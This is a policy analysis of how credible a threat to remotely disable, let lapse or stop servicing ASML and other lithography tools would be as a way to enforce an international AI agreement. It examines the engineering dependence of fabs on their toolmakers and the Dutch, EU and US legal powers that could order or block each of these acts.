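# Who would authorize the remote disabling of lithography tools, and whether the threat is credible

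## What is being threatened, and against whom

A lithography tool, or scanner, prints circuit patterns on silicon wafers, the discs that a chip factory (a "fab") later cuts into chips. Advanced chips, including those that train and run artificial intelligence, need the most precise of these tools, which very few companies can build. The Dutch company ASML holds about 83% of the world lithography market and all of its most advanced segment, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. The Japanese companies Nikon and Canon make older types.

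Because so few companies supply lithography tools, they might offer a way to enforce an international agreement limiting AI. If a state withdrew from the agreement and used its fabs for forbidden production, the toolmakers would remotely disable its lithography tools. The threat can deter a state only if the state believes that someone with the authority to disable the tools would do so, and that this would have the promised effect. Whether it would is partly an engineering question, and there is little public information about it.

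Such an agreement would probably monitor chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examine how states could check, for example, that nobody was training an AI system above an agreed size. They would start by locating the AI chips, and would rather track them through the supply chain than hunt for secret data centres, partly because the supply chain is narrow enough to watch. They consider cheating by a state with plenty of resources, but they don't cover enforcement, which starts to matter at breakout, when a state leaves or breaks the agreement and rushes to make the forbidden chips.

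Disabling lithography tools cuts off new chips but does not affect those a state already owns. The threat's effect therefore depends on how many chips the fabs finish between the withdrawal and the moment the tools fail. If the tools take a year to fail, the state could gain up to a year of output. A sudden stop is slightly more effective than this suggests, because each wafer returns to a scanner many times and half-made wafers would be stranded.

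### Two kinds of tool, and why both need their maker

The two most advanced kinds of tool differ in their light. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) tools use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and can print features of 13 nanometres in a single exposure. Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) tools send longer-wavelength light through a film of water, and the model most common in China resolves about 38 nanometres. A fab can get finer patterns out of a DUV tool by printing one layer in several passes, a technique called multi-patterning. The price is high: Tom's Hardware gives up to 34 patterning steps for a 7 nm chip, against nine with EUV. (Labels such as "7 nm" name generations of chip. Smaller means newer, and the number no longer measures anything in particular.)

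China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, has made 7 nm chips with DUV tools. According to *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026), there is currently no alternative to ASML's EUV machines for chips at 5 nm and below, though Tom's Hardware says multi-patterning can reach 5 nm at enormous cost. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* adds that, without good enough machines of its own, China can expand 7 nm output only by importing DUV tools. A Chinese breakout in the next few years would therefore rely on DUV tools and produce chips at about 7 nm.

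Chipmakers that use EUV also depend on DUV. On a 3 nm chip from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, EUV tools print only a handful of critical layers and DUV tools print the rest. Disabling only the DUV tools in an EUV fab would therefore stop the fab.

Owners of these machines depend on the manufacturer, ASML, long after delivery. The tools work within tolerances often smaller than an atom, and small drifts in alignment, temperature or vibration reduce the yield, the share of chips that work. Gilli and colleagues argue that having a machine does not mean being able to maintain it. ASML also writes the software that controls its tools.

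A vendor could exploit this dependence in three ways. It could send a command or software change that stops the tool (a remote stop). It could decline to renew a permission, key or update that the tool needs to keep running (a lapse). Or it could withdraw repairs, spare parts and software support and let the tool degrade (service withdrawal). Press coverage tends to call all three a "kill switch", but they have quite different weaknesses.

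### Remote stop

Nearly everything public about a remote shutdown comes from one Bloomberg article of May 2024, which the Taipei Times carried. Bloomberg relied on anonymous "people familiar with the matter". Two of them said US officials had privately raised concerns with Dutch and Taiwanese counterparts about a Chinese attack on Taiwan. Two others said ASML had reassured Dutch officials, when they met about that danger, that it could disable the machines remotely. The Netherlands had also run simulations of an invasion. The capability applied to ASML's EUV line. Bloomberg's sources said little about the method beyond that EUV tools need regular servicing and updates, and that ASML can force a shut-off as part of that. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment, and three US government bodies did not reply.

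Other journalists learned little more. TNW's *ASML could reportedly brick its machines in Taiwan if China invades* (2024) named software updates as the supposed method but called it uncertain whether ASML could do this. ASML declined to discuss a kill switch with The Register but confirmed that its equipment needs a lot of maintenance.

The nearest thing to an official confirmation came from Taiwan on 23 May 2024, but it was weaker than the headline of Bloomberg's report, *Taiwan Minister Says Chip Machines Can Be Remotely Shut Off* (2024). When a lawmaker asked about the first article, Wu Cheng-wen, the new technology minister, said "it can be done", but he was speaking of any machinery with an internet connection, including chip tools, and only "if it is linked online". Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had earlier told CNN that a military invasion would leave the company's factory "non-operable".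 He was describing a loss of outside support rather than a remote switch, since the reason he gave was that the plant depends on real-time contact with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, spare parts, engineering software and diagnosis.

ASML has since said more about how closely it monitors its tools. In June 2026 US officials told the company that they suspected an EUV machine had reached China. ASML denied it and argued that nobody could run one without its knowledge (Gore-Langton, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*, 2026). In December the Chinese technology site 快科技 covered an interview in which chief executive Christophe Fouquet said that ASML knows where every EUV tool is and how it is running (*ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆*, 2026). Neither remark confirms that ASML can disable a tool remotely, since it could know a machine's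 state without being able to stop it.

If the capability exists as Bloomberg's sources described it, using it would disable a scanner immediately. Whether the vendor could reverse this depends on the method, which nobody has made public. A software lock should be reversible, but a scanner left idle for months would probably need engineers on site before it printed well again.

The shut-off command also has to reach the tools. A state planning breakout can disconnect its fabs from outside networks beforehand, losing only whatever remote support it was still getting. This is hardly a problem in the Taiwan case, because TSMC owns the tools, would presumably want to keep them from an invader, and could help disable them. In a breakout, the owner's engineers have strong reason to work against the shut-off, and they know the date of the withdrawal before the vendor does.

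### Lapse

With a lapse, by contrast, the tool works only as long as the vendor keeps renewing something, so it stops if the vendor does nothing. Cutting the network does not help the owner, who would have to break the software protection instead.

How quickly a lapse takes effect depends on the renewal period the designers chose. Suppose a key lasts 90 days. A state that the vendor cuts off on a random date has 45 days left on average, but a state that picks its own date will withdraw the day after a renewal and keep nearly all 90. The vendor can reverse a lapse by renewing the key, so it is the easiest of the three acts to undo if a withdrawing state changes its mind.

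There is little sign that ASML's tools contain a key that disables them when it expires. The 2024 press accounts mention no such key, and the remark about a shut-off "as part of" servicing could just as well mean an ordinary command. The vendor would have to add the mechanism to machines already in the field through an update, which an owner who understood its purpose would refuse to install. Disabling tools this way would therefore require an agreement, with the consent of the states it might later be used against.

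### Service withdrawal

Nobody doubts that a vendor can stop servicing its tools, subject to its contracts. The dispute is over how long the tools then last.

Bloomberg's sources said that EUV machines need such frequent upkeep that they "quickly stop working" without ASML's spare parts, but did not say how long that would take. Some customers, including TSMC, do part of the routine maintenance themselves under joint service contracts. This might keep the machines running a little longer, but the customers would still need ASML's parts.

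Claims conflict on whether DUV tools would stop working without ASML's service. An undated news item, Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China*, reports that advanced DUV tools in Chinese fabs could become inoperable the year after a ban on service. Fouquet said nearly the opposite in November 2026, at an event where the other speaker was Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state. According to *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转* (王, 2026), on the Chinese news site Guancha, he said that if ASML left its Chinese customers' fabs, others would step in at once under another brand, and the machines would not necessarily stop. He said this had already happened with some competitors' equipment, and the fabs using it were still running. *ASML总裁急了* (快科技, 2026) lists Nikon, Canon and Chinese firms as possible substitutes. Nikon and Canon are Japanese,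 so the list would be shorter if Japan joined the threat.

Fouquet has an obvious interest in playing down what a cut-off would achieve, because service is a steady source of income for ASML. The company opposes the MATCH Act, a 2026 US bill that would press allies to stop servicing key tools in China. Still, other evidence points the same way. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines* relays a Financial Times account of fabs improving wafer stages, optics and sensors through secondary channels and independent engineers. People who can upgrade a scanner without its maker can presumably also repair one, up to a point. *ASML to build reuse-and-repair centre in Beijing despite US-China tech tensions*, a news text that Barnsley reposted on an industry forum, reports that ASML planned a "reuse and repair" centre in Beijing. Any spare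 parts and trained staff there would be within the Chinese government's reach if ASML withdrew.

DUV scanners would probably decline slowly and unevenly over months or years, with the most demanding work suffering first. Multi-patterned 7 nm layers need several exposures to line up almost perfectly, and a badly maintained scanner loses alignment. The decline would hurt AI chips more than car chips, which suits the purpose, but it would not stop a breakout in its first months.

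Engineers can return after a withdrawal of service, but conditions at the fabs may have changed by then. 快科技's *ASML CEO当众泼冷水* (2026) describes the worry that Chinese fabs, once cut off, would quickly learn to maintain the tools alone and would keep that skill whatever happened to the policy. ASML would also lose the ability to monitor the machines' condition. The threat can therefore be carried out with full effect only once, and a partial cut-off beforehand, of the kind the MATCH Act proposes, would weaken it.

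### Where the tools stand

The threatened action with the strongest reported effect applies to EUV tools, which ASML has never sold to a customer in China. According to 快科技, ASML responded to US suspicions with a list showing 314 EUV tools in operation worldwide, 26 retired and none in mainland China. The US government has published no evidence to the contrary.

China has a large stock of DUV tools. The Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimated that Chinese chipmakers had about 343 immersion tools at the start of 2026, according to *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (Shilov, 2026). WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026) lists 270 of ASML's NXT:1980i, 22 of the newer NXT:2050i and six NXT:2000i. Outsiders don't know how many still run, and ASML's published accounts are not detailed enough to check the figures. The centre also thinks that 179 of the 270 NXT:1980i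 tools arrived in 2024 and 2025. If so, about two-thirds of them are less than three years old, which is an advantage for a state that expects to go without service.

Not all of China's lithography tools come from ASML, so an order that bound only ASML would leave some untouched. A supply-chain executive told Nikkei in *Can China build its own ASML?* that most Chinese production lines were using ASML or Nikon machines. China has also begun to build its own immersion tools, which no foreign vendor can disable. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* puts output at around five in 2026 and perhaps 20 in 2027, against roughly 130 a year from ASML.

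The EUV tools are in the territory of the United States and its partners. Published totals aren't broken down by country, but the buyers are known. TSMC has taken more EUV machines than any other chipmaker. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Intel in Oregon have all received High-NA tools, the newest and most expensive kind of EUV, and SK hynix ordered about 30 more EUV systems in early 2026. A Reuters text on SemiWiki lists Japan among the allies that can buy EUV.

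| State | EUV tools | Immersion DUV tools | Acts with some public evidence behind them |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | None, by ASML's account | About 343 (estimate); number running unknown | Service withdrawal, with disputed effect |
| Taiwan | Yes; TSMC is the largest buyer | Yes; no figure | Remote stop of EUV (anonymous sources); service withdrawal |
| South Korea | Yes; Samsung and SK hynix | Yes; no figure | As for Taiwan |
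| United States | Yes; Intel among the buyers | Yes; no figure | As for Taiwan |
| Japan | Open to buyers there | Yes; no figure | As for Taiwan, for any EUV tools; Japan is also home to Nikon and Canon |

On the public evidence, the kill switch would work best against Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. Against China, it would work more slowly and be easier to evade. An agreement that bound Washington as well as Beijing would therefore expose American fabs to the more effective threat, at least on paper. But the tools that matter most to the United States may be abroad. A TSMC executive said in May 2024 that the company made 99% of the world's AI accelerators, the specialised chips that an AI agreement would limit, and most of TSMC's fabs are in Taiwan. To stop an American breakout, a vendor would have to disable machines in a third country that had not broken the agreement.

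## What the Dutch government can order ASML to do

An order to disable a withdrawing state's fabs would most naturally come from the Dutch government, because ASML is a Dutch company. It built every EUV tool in use and about 300 of the 343 immersion tools thought to be in China. The government can already refuse ASML permission to send a foreign fab spare parts, software or technical knowledge, though withdrawing service in this way works slowly. No Dutch statute clearly allows the government to make ASML send a command that stops a customer's machine.

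### What an export licence covers

The EU's Dual-Use Regulation governs exports of goods that have both civilian and military uses. Companies need a licence to export the goods listed in its Annex I from the EU. Article 9 lets member states control other goods for reasons of public security or human rights, and the Netherlands does this through Article 4 of its Strategic Goods Decree. The state secretary for foreign trade may require a licence for an unlisted good or ban its export, according to the government's note to the *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025), an order in the official gazette, the Staatscourant.

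The Dutch list of chipmaking equipment began with the Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), which took effect on 1 September 2023. A year later the government added older lithography tools. In November 2025 the European Commission moved part of the list, including the newer immersion tools, to Annex I, the EU list. The older immersion tools remain on the Dutch list, which covers tools that use light of at least 193 nm, can print features of 45 nm or smaller, and have an overlay (the error in placing one pattern on top of another) of more than 1.5 and at most 2.4 nm. This appears to include ASML's NXT:1980i, the most common immersion tool in China. If so, a Dutch minister can tighten the rules for most of the Chinese stock without waiting for an EU decision.

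The government controls service through the export of specially designed parts, software and technology, and does not license repair as such, as Klever (2024), then minister for foreign trade, explained in answers to parliament, *Vragen van het lid Dassen*. Since 7 September 2024 these controls have also applied to the older lithography tools, including their spare parts. The current order covers software specially designed for the "use" of those tools and the technology necessary for that use. Annex I defines "use" as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. The order also covers equipment that raises a tool's hourly output of wafers by 1% or more, so upgrade kits that do this need a licence too.

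Some repairs involve no export from the Netherlands, such as when an engineer in Shanghai fits a part from a local warehouse using what the local office already knows. The Dual-Use Regulation has separate rules for technical assistance, which includes repair and maintenance. But a provider generally needs a licence for it only after the authorities have told the provider that the equipment may be used for certain purposes, chiefly weapons of mass destruction or military use in a country under an arms embargo. Those purposes do not include making AI chips in breach of an agreement. If ASML has parts and trained staff in China, as the planned repair centre in Beijing suggests it will, the government would need some other legal basis to stop those repairs.

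### Refusing an act and ordering one

Under a licence system, the government decides on applications from exporters. In *Vragen van de leden Kamminga en Martens-America*, Klever (2024) told other members of parliament that the government's measures apply to the products companies want to export, not to the companies themselves. The minister can stop ASML from sending a replacement lens to a Chinese fab by refusing its application, but has nothing to refuse if ASML doesn't apply. Even after a refusal, the scanner can run for as long as the fab can keep it going by other means.

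A remote stop requires ASML to do something it would otherwise not do, and the licensing rules could even hinder it. If ASML stopped the tool through a software update, the update would presumably count as software for the use of a listed tool, and sending it to China would be an export. On a literal reading of the rules, ASML would need a licence to send it. The minister could grant one at once, but ASML would not have to use it.

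Export controls are much better suited to letting a scanner stop working than to making ASML disable it. If a scanner needed a new key every 90 days, the key would probably count as controlled software or technology, and the minister could stop the tool by refusing a licence for the next key. However, no such key is known to exist.

### The servicing licences since 2024

In August 2024 Bloomberg reported that the Dutch government would not renew some of ASML's servicing licences when they expired at the end of that year. The licences covered maintenance and spare parts for ASML's best immersion tools in Chinese fabs, according to the summary of the story in *ASML faces more restrictions in China* (van Gerven, 2024). Washington had reportedly threatened to halt the servicing if the Netherlands and Japan did not.

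Klever neither confirmed nor denied this in October. She told parliament that requiring licences did not mean the government would stop granting them. Officials would judge each application by the nature of the goods, the stated end use and the end user. When asked how many licences for parts were in force for machines in China, and how many would expire that year, she declined to discuss individual licences.

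There seems to be no public record of what happened to the licences at the end of 2024. ASML evidently kept servicing its Chinese customers. In May 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the MATCH Act could prevent ASML from maintaining machines it had already delivered to SMIC and four other Chinese chipmakers, which implies that the maintenance was still going on. The minister's answer likewise described a ban on unlicensed service as something the bill might bring about. Fouquet also spoke of a cut-off in November 2026 as something that had not yet happened. The government most likely renewed the licences or issued new ones, perhaps with undisclosed conditions.

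Later orders suggest that the government usually lets existing licences run their course. When Klever widened the controls again in the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025), licences already granted stayed under the old rules. When part of the list moved to Annex I that November, Customs replaced the affected licences with EU ones for the rest of their term. The government would have to depart from this practice to cut off a withdrawing state quickly. Article 16 of the Dual-Use Regulation allows it to suspend or revoke a licence. At the start of 2024, ASML announced that the government had partly revoked a licence to ship NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i tools, which affected a few customers in China.

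### Who decides a refusal

The Ministry of Foreign Affairs makes export-control policy, and Customs carries out the Strategic Goods Decree. After a withdrawal, officials there would propose refusing ASML's pending applications and suspending the licences in force. The civilian and military intelligence services, the AIVD and the MIVD, could tell them what the fabs were making. The services advise, and the minister responsible for foreign trade decides. (The title changes with the cabinet. Klever signed the 2024 order as minister, A. de Vries the November 2025 order as state secretary, and the post is now a minister's again.)

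The whole cabinet does not have to approve a licence decision, though a decision to cut off Chinese fabs would certainly reach the prime minister. Parliament has no vote, but its members can question the minister afterwards. On individual licences, they can expect the answer Klever gave. ASML could lodge an objection and then go to court. Under general Dutch administrative law, neither step suspends the decision, but a judge can suspend it in urgent proceedings.

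If the existing lists had a gap, the minister could fill it quickly. Minister Klever signed the *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) on 2 September 2024, the Staatscourant published it on 6 September, and it took effect the next day. The January 2025 extension took longer, coming into force eleven weeks after signature, which gave companies time to prepare.

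The law would thus allow a refusal within days, but the government's stated policy makes it hard to promise one in advance. Sjoerdsma (2026), the current minister for foreign trade, set out that policy on 12 May 2026 in reply to questions about the MATCH Act. He said that Dutch export controls are country-neutral, meaning that they apply to goods whatever the destination, that officials assess each application on its merits, and that export control is not an export ban. Sjoerdsma (2026) repeated this almost word for word on 15 June. Both times members asked whether a ban on service would force ASML to break its contracts, and he left that part of the question unanswered.

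The policy predates the dispute with Washington. The Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) also stressed that officials would decide case by case and that the new requirement was not an export ban. The only geographical limit it mentions is that the requirement applies to destinations outside the EU, so in principle the requirement covers parts for fabs in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States as well as China.

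A threat to a withdrawing state needs nearly the opposite of case-by-case review. It names a country, covers every application from that country's fabs, and works as a ban for as long as the breach lasts. Officials could partly reconcile the two. They already consider the end use and the end user, so they could refuse, one at a time, every application for a fab that was making forbidden chips. They could cite national security as the ground, since Klever justified the 2024 extension by pointing out that older machines can help make chips for advanced military uses. But a minister who announced beforehand that all such applications would fail would be deciding cases before seeing them, which would depart from the policy and might give ASML a ground for appeal.

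The government also wants to establish the facts for itself. After US officials said they suspected that an EUV tool was in China, Sjoerdsma (2026), in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, told parliament in July that the Dutch authorities decide on enforcement under Dutch law, based on objective facts and their own assessment of the risk. He agreed that unproven allegations or foreign pressure should not steer Dutch controls. If a state announced its withdrawal from the agreement and openly retooled its fabs, the evidence would easily meet this standard. If it stayed in the agreement and cheated, the Dutch would first want proof, and its fabs would keep producing while they looked for it.

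### Laws that might compel a remote stop

The Goods Availability Act (Wet beschikbaarheid goederen) looks the most promising, because it lets a minister order a private company to act. The Staatsblad's *Wet van 10 Juli 1952* (1952), the original text in the statute book, covers anyone who owns, possesses, uses or otherwise holds a good. A minister may order the holder to leave the good as it is, make specified changes to it, not use it up, or maintain it properly. "Goods" include intangible ones, and the holder may have to carry out the order abroad. A holder who deliberately disobeys risks up to two years in prison. The minister may also have the work done at the holder's expense and with the holder's equipment, and the holder's staff must help.

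A government lawyer could argue that this text allows the minister to order a remote stop. ASML holds the software and whatever codes it uses to access its tools. These are intangible goods, so the minister could order ASML to change them in a way that stops the scanners.

The case has two weak points. First, a Chinese fab owns, possesses and uses its scanner, so ASML is not the holder, and the order could apply only to what ASML itself keeps. The second and greater obstacle is the purpose of the Act. Ministers may give an order only if they consider it necessary to keep goods available, and stopping a scanner makes a good unavailable. The wording has changed since 1952, but this condition remains. The current Article 2, which members of parliament quoted to Karremans, then minister of economic affairs, refers to keeping goods available "in preparation for emergencies" (Karremans 2025, *Vragen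 van de leden Verouden, Kouwenhoven en Saris*). Karremans read "emergency" broadly, saying that a serious threat to the country's economic security could count and that the emergency need only be conceivable. That helps a minister show that there is an emergency, but the order must still keep something available.

The Act works well for withdrawing service. A minister could forbid ASML to move its stock of spare parts, arguing that Dutch and other European fabs would need them in a crisis. This would give the government a second way to keep the parts in the country if a court suspended a refusal to grant licences.

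The government has used the Act once, on 30 September 2025, when Karremans applied it to Nexperia, a chipmaker with a Chinese owner. This was its first use since 1952, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). The order barred any change to the company's assets, intellectual property, business or staff for a year. In answers published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the government said it had designed the order to leave normal production and exports alone. Because the order only required Nexperia to refrain from certain actions, it is no precedent for making a company act against its customers.

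The order shows how fast a Dutch government can move. According to the timeline for parliament in *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (Karremans, 2025), the ministry received its first concrete signals on 18 September, decided in principle on 25 September and issued the order on 30 September. In between, the minister consulted the prime minister, the deputy prime ministers, the ministers of foreign affairs and defence, and the state secretary for foreign trade. The cabinet acted even though it was a caretaker government in the middle of an election campaign.

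Parliament learned of the order two weeks later, from a letter of 14 October. Karremans defended the secrecy by saying that telling more people would have made the feared transfers more likely. But he told the Chinese government almost immediately, under a policy of "no surprises". A government that meant to stop scanners remotely would need more secrecy than that, because a fab that had been warned could unplug the network cable.

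Any minister may give an order under the Act, as Karremans noted in the Staatscourant's *Aanwijzingsbesluit toezichthoudende ambtenaren Wet beschikbaarheid goederen* (2025), which appointed officials to supervise compliance. The minister of economic affairs has to agree. Under an amendment in the Staatsblad's *Wet van 5 juli 1962* (1962), the defence minister's orders for military defence take priority over the others. Supervision abroad depends on the host country. Karremans contacted Germany and the United Kingdom early on, partly to arrange oversight of Nexperia's plants there. China would not help with such oversight. The ministry could still supervise a remote stop, since ASML's staff could send the command from the Netherlands, but it would have great difficulty supervising an order that also covered ASML's engineers and warehouses in China.

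#### The Sanctions Act

The Sanctions Act 1977 is a closer match for a treaty. The text in the Staatsblad (1980) allows the government to make rules to carry out decisions or recommendations of international organisations, or international agreements, that concern peace and security or the international legal order. An agreement limiting AI could well qualify. According to *Sanctiewet 1977 (Sw)*, an overview by the Dutch central bank (DNB), a ministerial order is enough to carry out a treaty obligation or a binding decision. Anything non-binding needs a government decree, which takes longer because the cabinet has to adopt it after advice from the Council of State.

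The rules may cover traffic in goods and services, so the government could ban all service to the withdrawing state's fabs, including repairs that involve no export. That would close the gap in the licensing rules, at least for people and companies under Dutch jurisdiction. The government already takes this approach with Russia, and said in December 2024, in answers published by the Tweede Kamer, that it relied mainly on sanctions to keep strategic goods and services from the Russian war industry. The rules are a poorer fit for an order to switch off a machine, because switching one off is hard to describe as traffic in anything. Sanctions law forbids dealings, and when it requires action, such as freezing bank accounts, that action is mostly a refusal to deal.

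New legislation may loosen this limit a little. The Tweede Kamer's *Eindverslag wetgevingsrapporteurschap Wet internationale sanctiemaatregelen* describes a bill of 19 February 2026 that would replace most of the 1977 Act. The text on the website of the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, defines sanctions as "restrictive measures" that flow from a treaty, a decision or an international arrangement, together with measures for carrying them out. If a treaty obliged the Netherlands to ensure that ASML's tools stopped working, a minister could argue that an order to ASML was a measure for carrying out the restriction. Without such a clause, the argument would be weak.

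#### Emergency law

Dutch emergency powers are spread over many statutes and lie dormant until the government activates them. *Modernisering noodwetgeving Verkeer en Waterstaat en Economische Zaken* (Tweede Kamer, 2004), the government's memorandum to a bill that updated several of these statutes, gives two conditions for using the powers. Something must threaten a vital interest, and the normal powers must be insufficient to deal with it. The memorandum includes the international legal order and economic security among the vital interests, so a breakout could meet the first condition. ASML could object that the second is not met because the government has not yet tried refusing licences. The government would have to reply that a refusal takes too long to have an effect, which is true but concedes that its main threat is slow.

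The usual procedure, which the Staatsblad's *Wet van 2 december 2004 tot modernisering noodwetgeving Verkeer en Waterstaat* (2004) sets out for aviation, starts with a royal decree on the prime minister's proposal. The government must then immediately send parliament a bill on whether the powers should stay in force, and the powers lapse if parliament rejects it. If there is no time to wait for the decree, ministers can act first, as they did during the Limburg floods in early 1995.

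A royal decree activates only powers that parliament has already written into law, such as requisitioning transport or directing air traffic. According to NIPV's *Bevoegdhedenschema 9 schaarste algemeen*, an overview from the Dutch institute for public safety, the Requisitioning Act allows any minister, with the agreement of economic affairs, to claim the ownership or use of things. The state might take over ASML's servers under this act, but it would still need ASML's engineers to operate them. The 2004 bill proposed a duty to perform, which sounds more useful, but placed it in the Distribution Act of 1939, a law about sharing out scarce supplies.

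The government has also relied on unwritten emergency law, as in the Limburg floods. The memorandum's examples all involve skipping a procedure to use an existing power sooner. A cabinet would have a much weaker legal case for using emergency law to create a new power over how a company treats foreign customers.

### If ASML acted without an order

If ASML stopped the tools on its own initiative or under pressure from a foreign government, its managers would risk prosecution under Dutch criminal law. Article 138b of the Criminal Code makes it an offence to intentionally and unlawfully block the use of a computer system by sending it data, and Article 350a does the same for making stored data unusable. A scanner runs on computers, so a remote stop would probably meet either description, whether by a command or a software change. The law would apply even if the machine were in China, because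 the person sending the command would be in the Netherlands.

The argument would be about whether ASML acted "unlawfully". If the owner agrees to the shutdown, there is no offence, which is another reason the Taiwan case is easier. In a breakout, the owner would object. ASML could then point to its contracts, if they allow it to suspend software or switch off a machine when a customer breaks export rules, but those contracts are not public. Without such a term, ASML would have to argue that preventing a dangerous treaty breach justified the act, and it is uncertain whether a Dutch court would accept that.

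Withholding a part or a new key is legally much safer, because it neither sends nor alters data and so doesn't fit these offences. The customer may still sue for breach of contract. An expiry mechanism that ASML had hidden in its software would be more doubtful, because installing it without the customer's knowledge could itself count as unlawful interference. Getting the customer's written consent beforehand would avoid this problem.

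A government order would change ASML's legal position, because under Article 43 of the Dutch Criminal Code a person who carries out an official order from the competent authority is not punishable. If a minister issued the order under the Goods Availability Act and a court later held that the Act did not authorize it, the minister might not count as the competent authority, and ASML's protection would be in doubt. Careful lawyers at the company would therefore ask for an order with an indisputable legal basis, which no Dutch minister can currently give for a remote stop. The Dutch public prosecutor might well decline to charge a company that had done what the cabinet wanted. Chinese prosecutors would take a different view, which could expose ASML's employees in China to prosecution.

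### Basis, signatory and delay for each act

Each delay below is an estimate of the time from the government's decision until it takes legal effect plus, where known, the time the tools then take to fail. The estimates are based on how quickly the government changed the export rules in 2024 and issued the Nexperia order in 2025.

| Act | Legal basis | Who signs | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service withdrawal (parts, software, technology) | Dual-Use Regulation and the Dutch order on chip equipment | Minister or state secretary for foreign trade | Days to refuse new licences or suspend old ones; then months or years before DUV tools fail |
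| Service withdrawal (all repairs, including those without an export) | Sanctions Act, once an international agreement or decision exists | Responsible minister if the obligation is binding; otherwise the cabinet by decree | Days to weeks by ministerial order, probably months by decree |
| Lapse | As for parts and software, if a key counts as controlled software or technology | Minister or state secretary for foreign trade | Days to refuse; the tool stops when its current key expires. No tool is known to have such a key |
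| Remote stop | Goods Availability Act, on a strained reading | Any minister, with the agreement of economic affairs | About five days, going by Nexperia; open to challenge in court |
| Remote stop | Emergency law, though no existing power clearly fits | Royal decree on the prime minister's proposal, then the minister concerned | Days, or at once in extreme urgency; parliament can end it |
| Remote stop | A new statute | Government and both houses of parliament | Months at the least |

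## What Washington and Tokyo can compel or block

No American company makes advanced scanners, but ASML's scanners contain American parts, and US export law applies to those parts abroad. Washington can use that law to forbid much of the service that keeps a foreign tool running, and to punish a company that provides it anyway. It has no clear power to make ASML's Dutch headquarters send a command that stops a machine. Japan can forbid its own toolmakers to help a withdrawing state, but it seems not to have publicly committed to doing so.

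### How US law reaches a Dutch machine

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the US Commerce Department to require a licence for any item subject to its Export Administration Regulations, including American-made parts anywhere in the world. Many of ASML's DUV tools use lasers made by Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, and fabs have to replace the lasers' discharge chambers as they wear out. If Commerce refused licences for the chambers, those fabs would eventually run short of them, even if the Dutch government took no action.

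A machine built abroad can also be subject to the regulations because of its American content. The usual threshold is 25% of the machine's value. According to press reports in 2020, ASML's EUV tool fell below it, which is why the first Trump administration had to lobby the Dutch government to stop a sale to China. In October 2023 Commerce lowered the threshold to zero for the older immersion tools if they were bound for advanced Chinese fabs, so a single American part was enough. It exempted machines from countries that control exports of the same tools themselves. The Netherlands began to do so in September 2024, which returned the decision to the Dutch government.

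The foreign direct product rule can apply to a machine with no American parts. It subjects a foreign product to the US regulations if the maker used certain American technology or software to produce it, or produced it in a plant whose main equipment was made with such technology. In 2020 Commerce used the rule to stop TSMC from making chips in Taiwan for Huawei, the Chinese phone and chip company, and TSMC complied. In December 2024 Commerce extended the rule to more chipmaking equipment, but exempted equipment from a list of countries that includes the Netherlands and Japan.

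Washington could claim jurisdiction over most of what ASML sends to China. The exemptions for allies are a political choice, and the Commerce Department could remove them quickly because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it change the rules without first publishing a proposal and waiting for comments.

In October 2022 Commerce also barred "US persons", meaning American citizens, permanent residents and companies, from supporting the production of advanced chips in China without a licence, including by servicing equipment. ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers while it worked out what the rule meant. A year later Commerce exempted individuals who work for companies based in allied countries, but not American toolmakers. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials may not service restricted Chinese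 fabs, while ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still may.

Commerce can act against one company without a new rule by sending an "is informed" letter, which tells the company that a particular item or customer now requires a licence. In November 2024 it used such a letter to make TSMC stop shipping certain AI chips to Chinese customers, and the order took effect within days. A letter to ASML would be the fastest American response to a breakout, but it could cover only items already subject to the regulations, and ASML would need to determine which Dutch parts those were.

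A company that ignores a licence requirement faces a criminal fine of up to $1 million for each violation, and its managers face up to 20 years in prison. Commerce can also cut the company off from American goods. It did this in April 2018 to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, which announced within weeks that its main operations had ceased. ASML would be in a similar position, because it cannot build new scanners without light sources. It would find Washington hard to defy even if a Dutch court held that the American rule had no force in the Netherlands.

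### Forbidding service and ordering a stop

American export controls, like the Dutch ones, can forbid ASML to act on a machine but cannot make it act. New legislation could also hinder a remote stop. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) defines servicing to include remote work and "updating software or firmware", so where its controls applied, Commerce would have a policy of refusing a licence for a shut-off sent as an update. Nobody drafted the bill with this use in mind, and an administration that wanted the command sent would presumably find a way round the policy.

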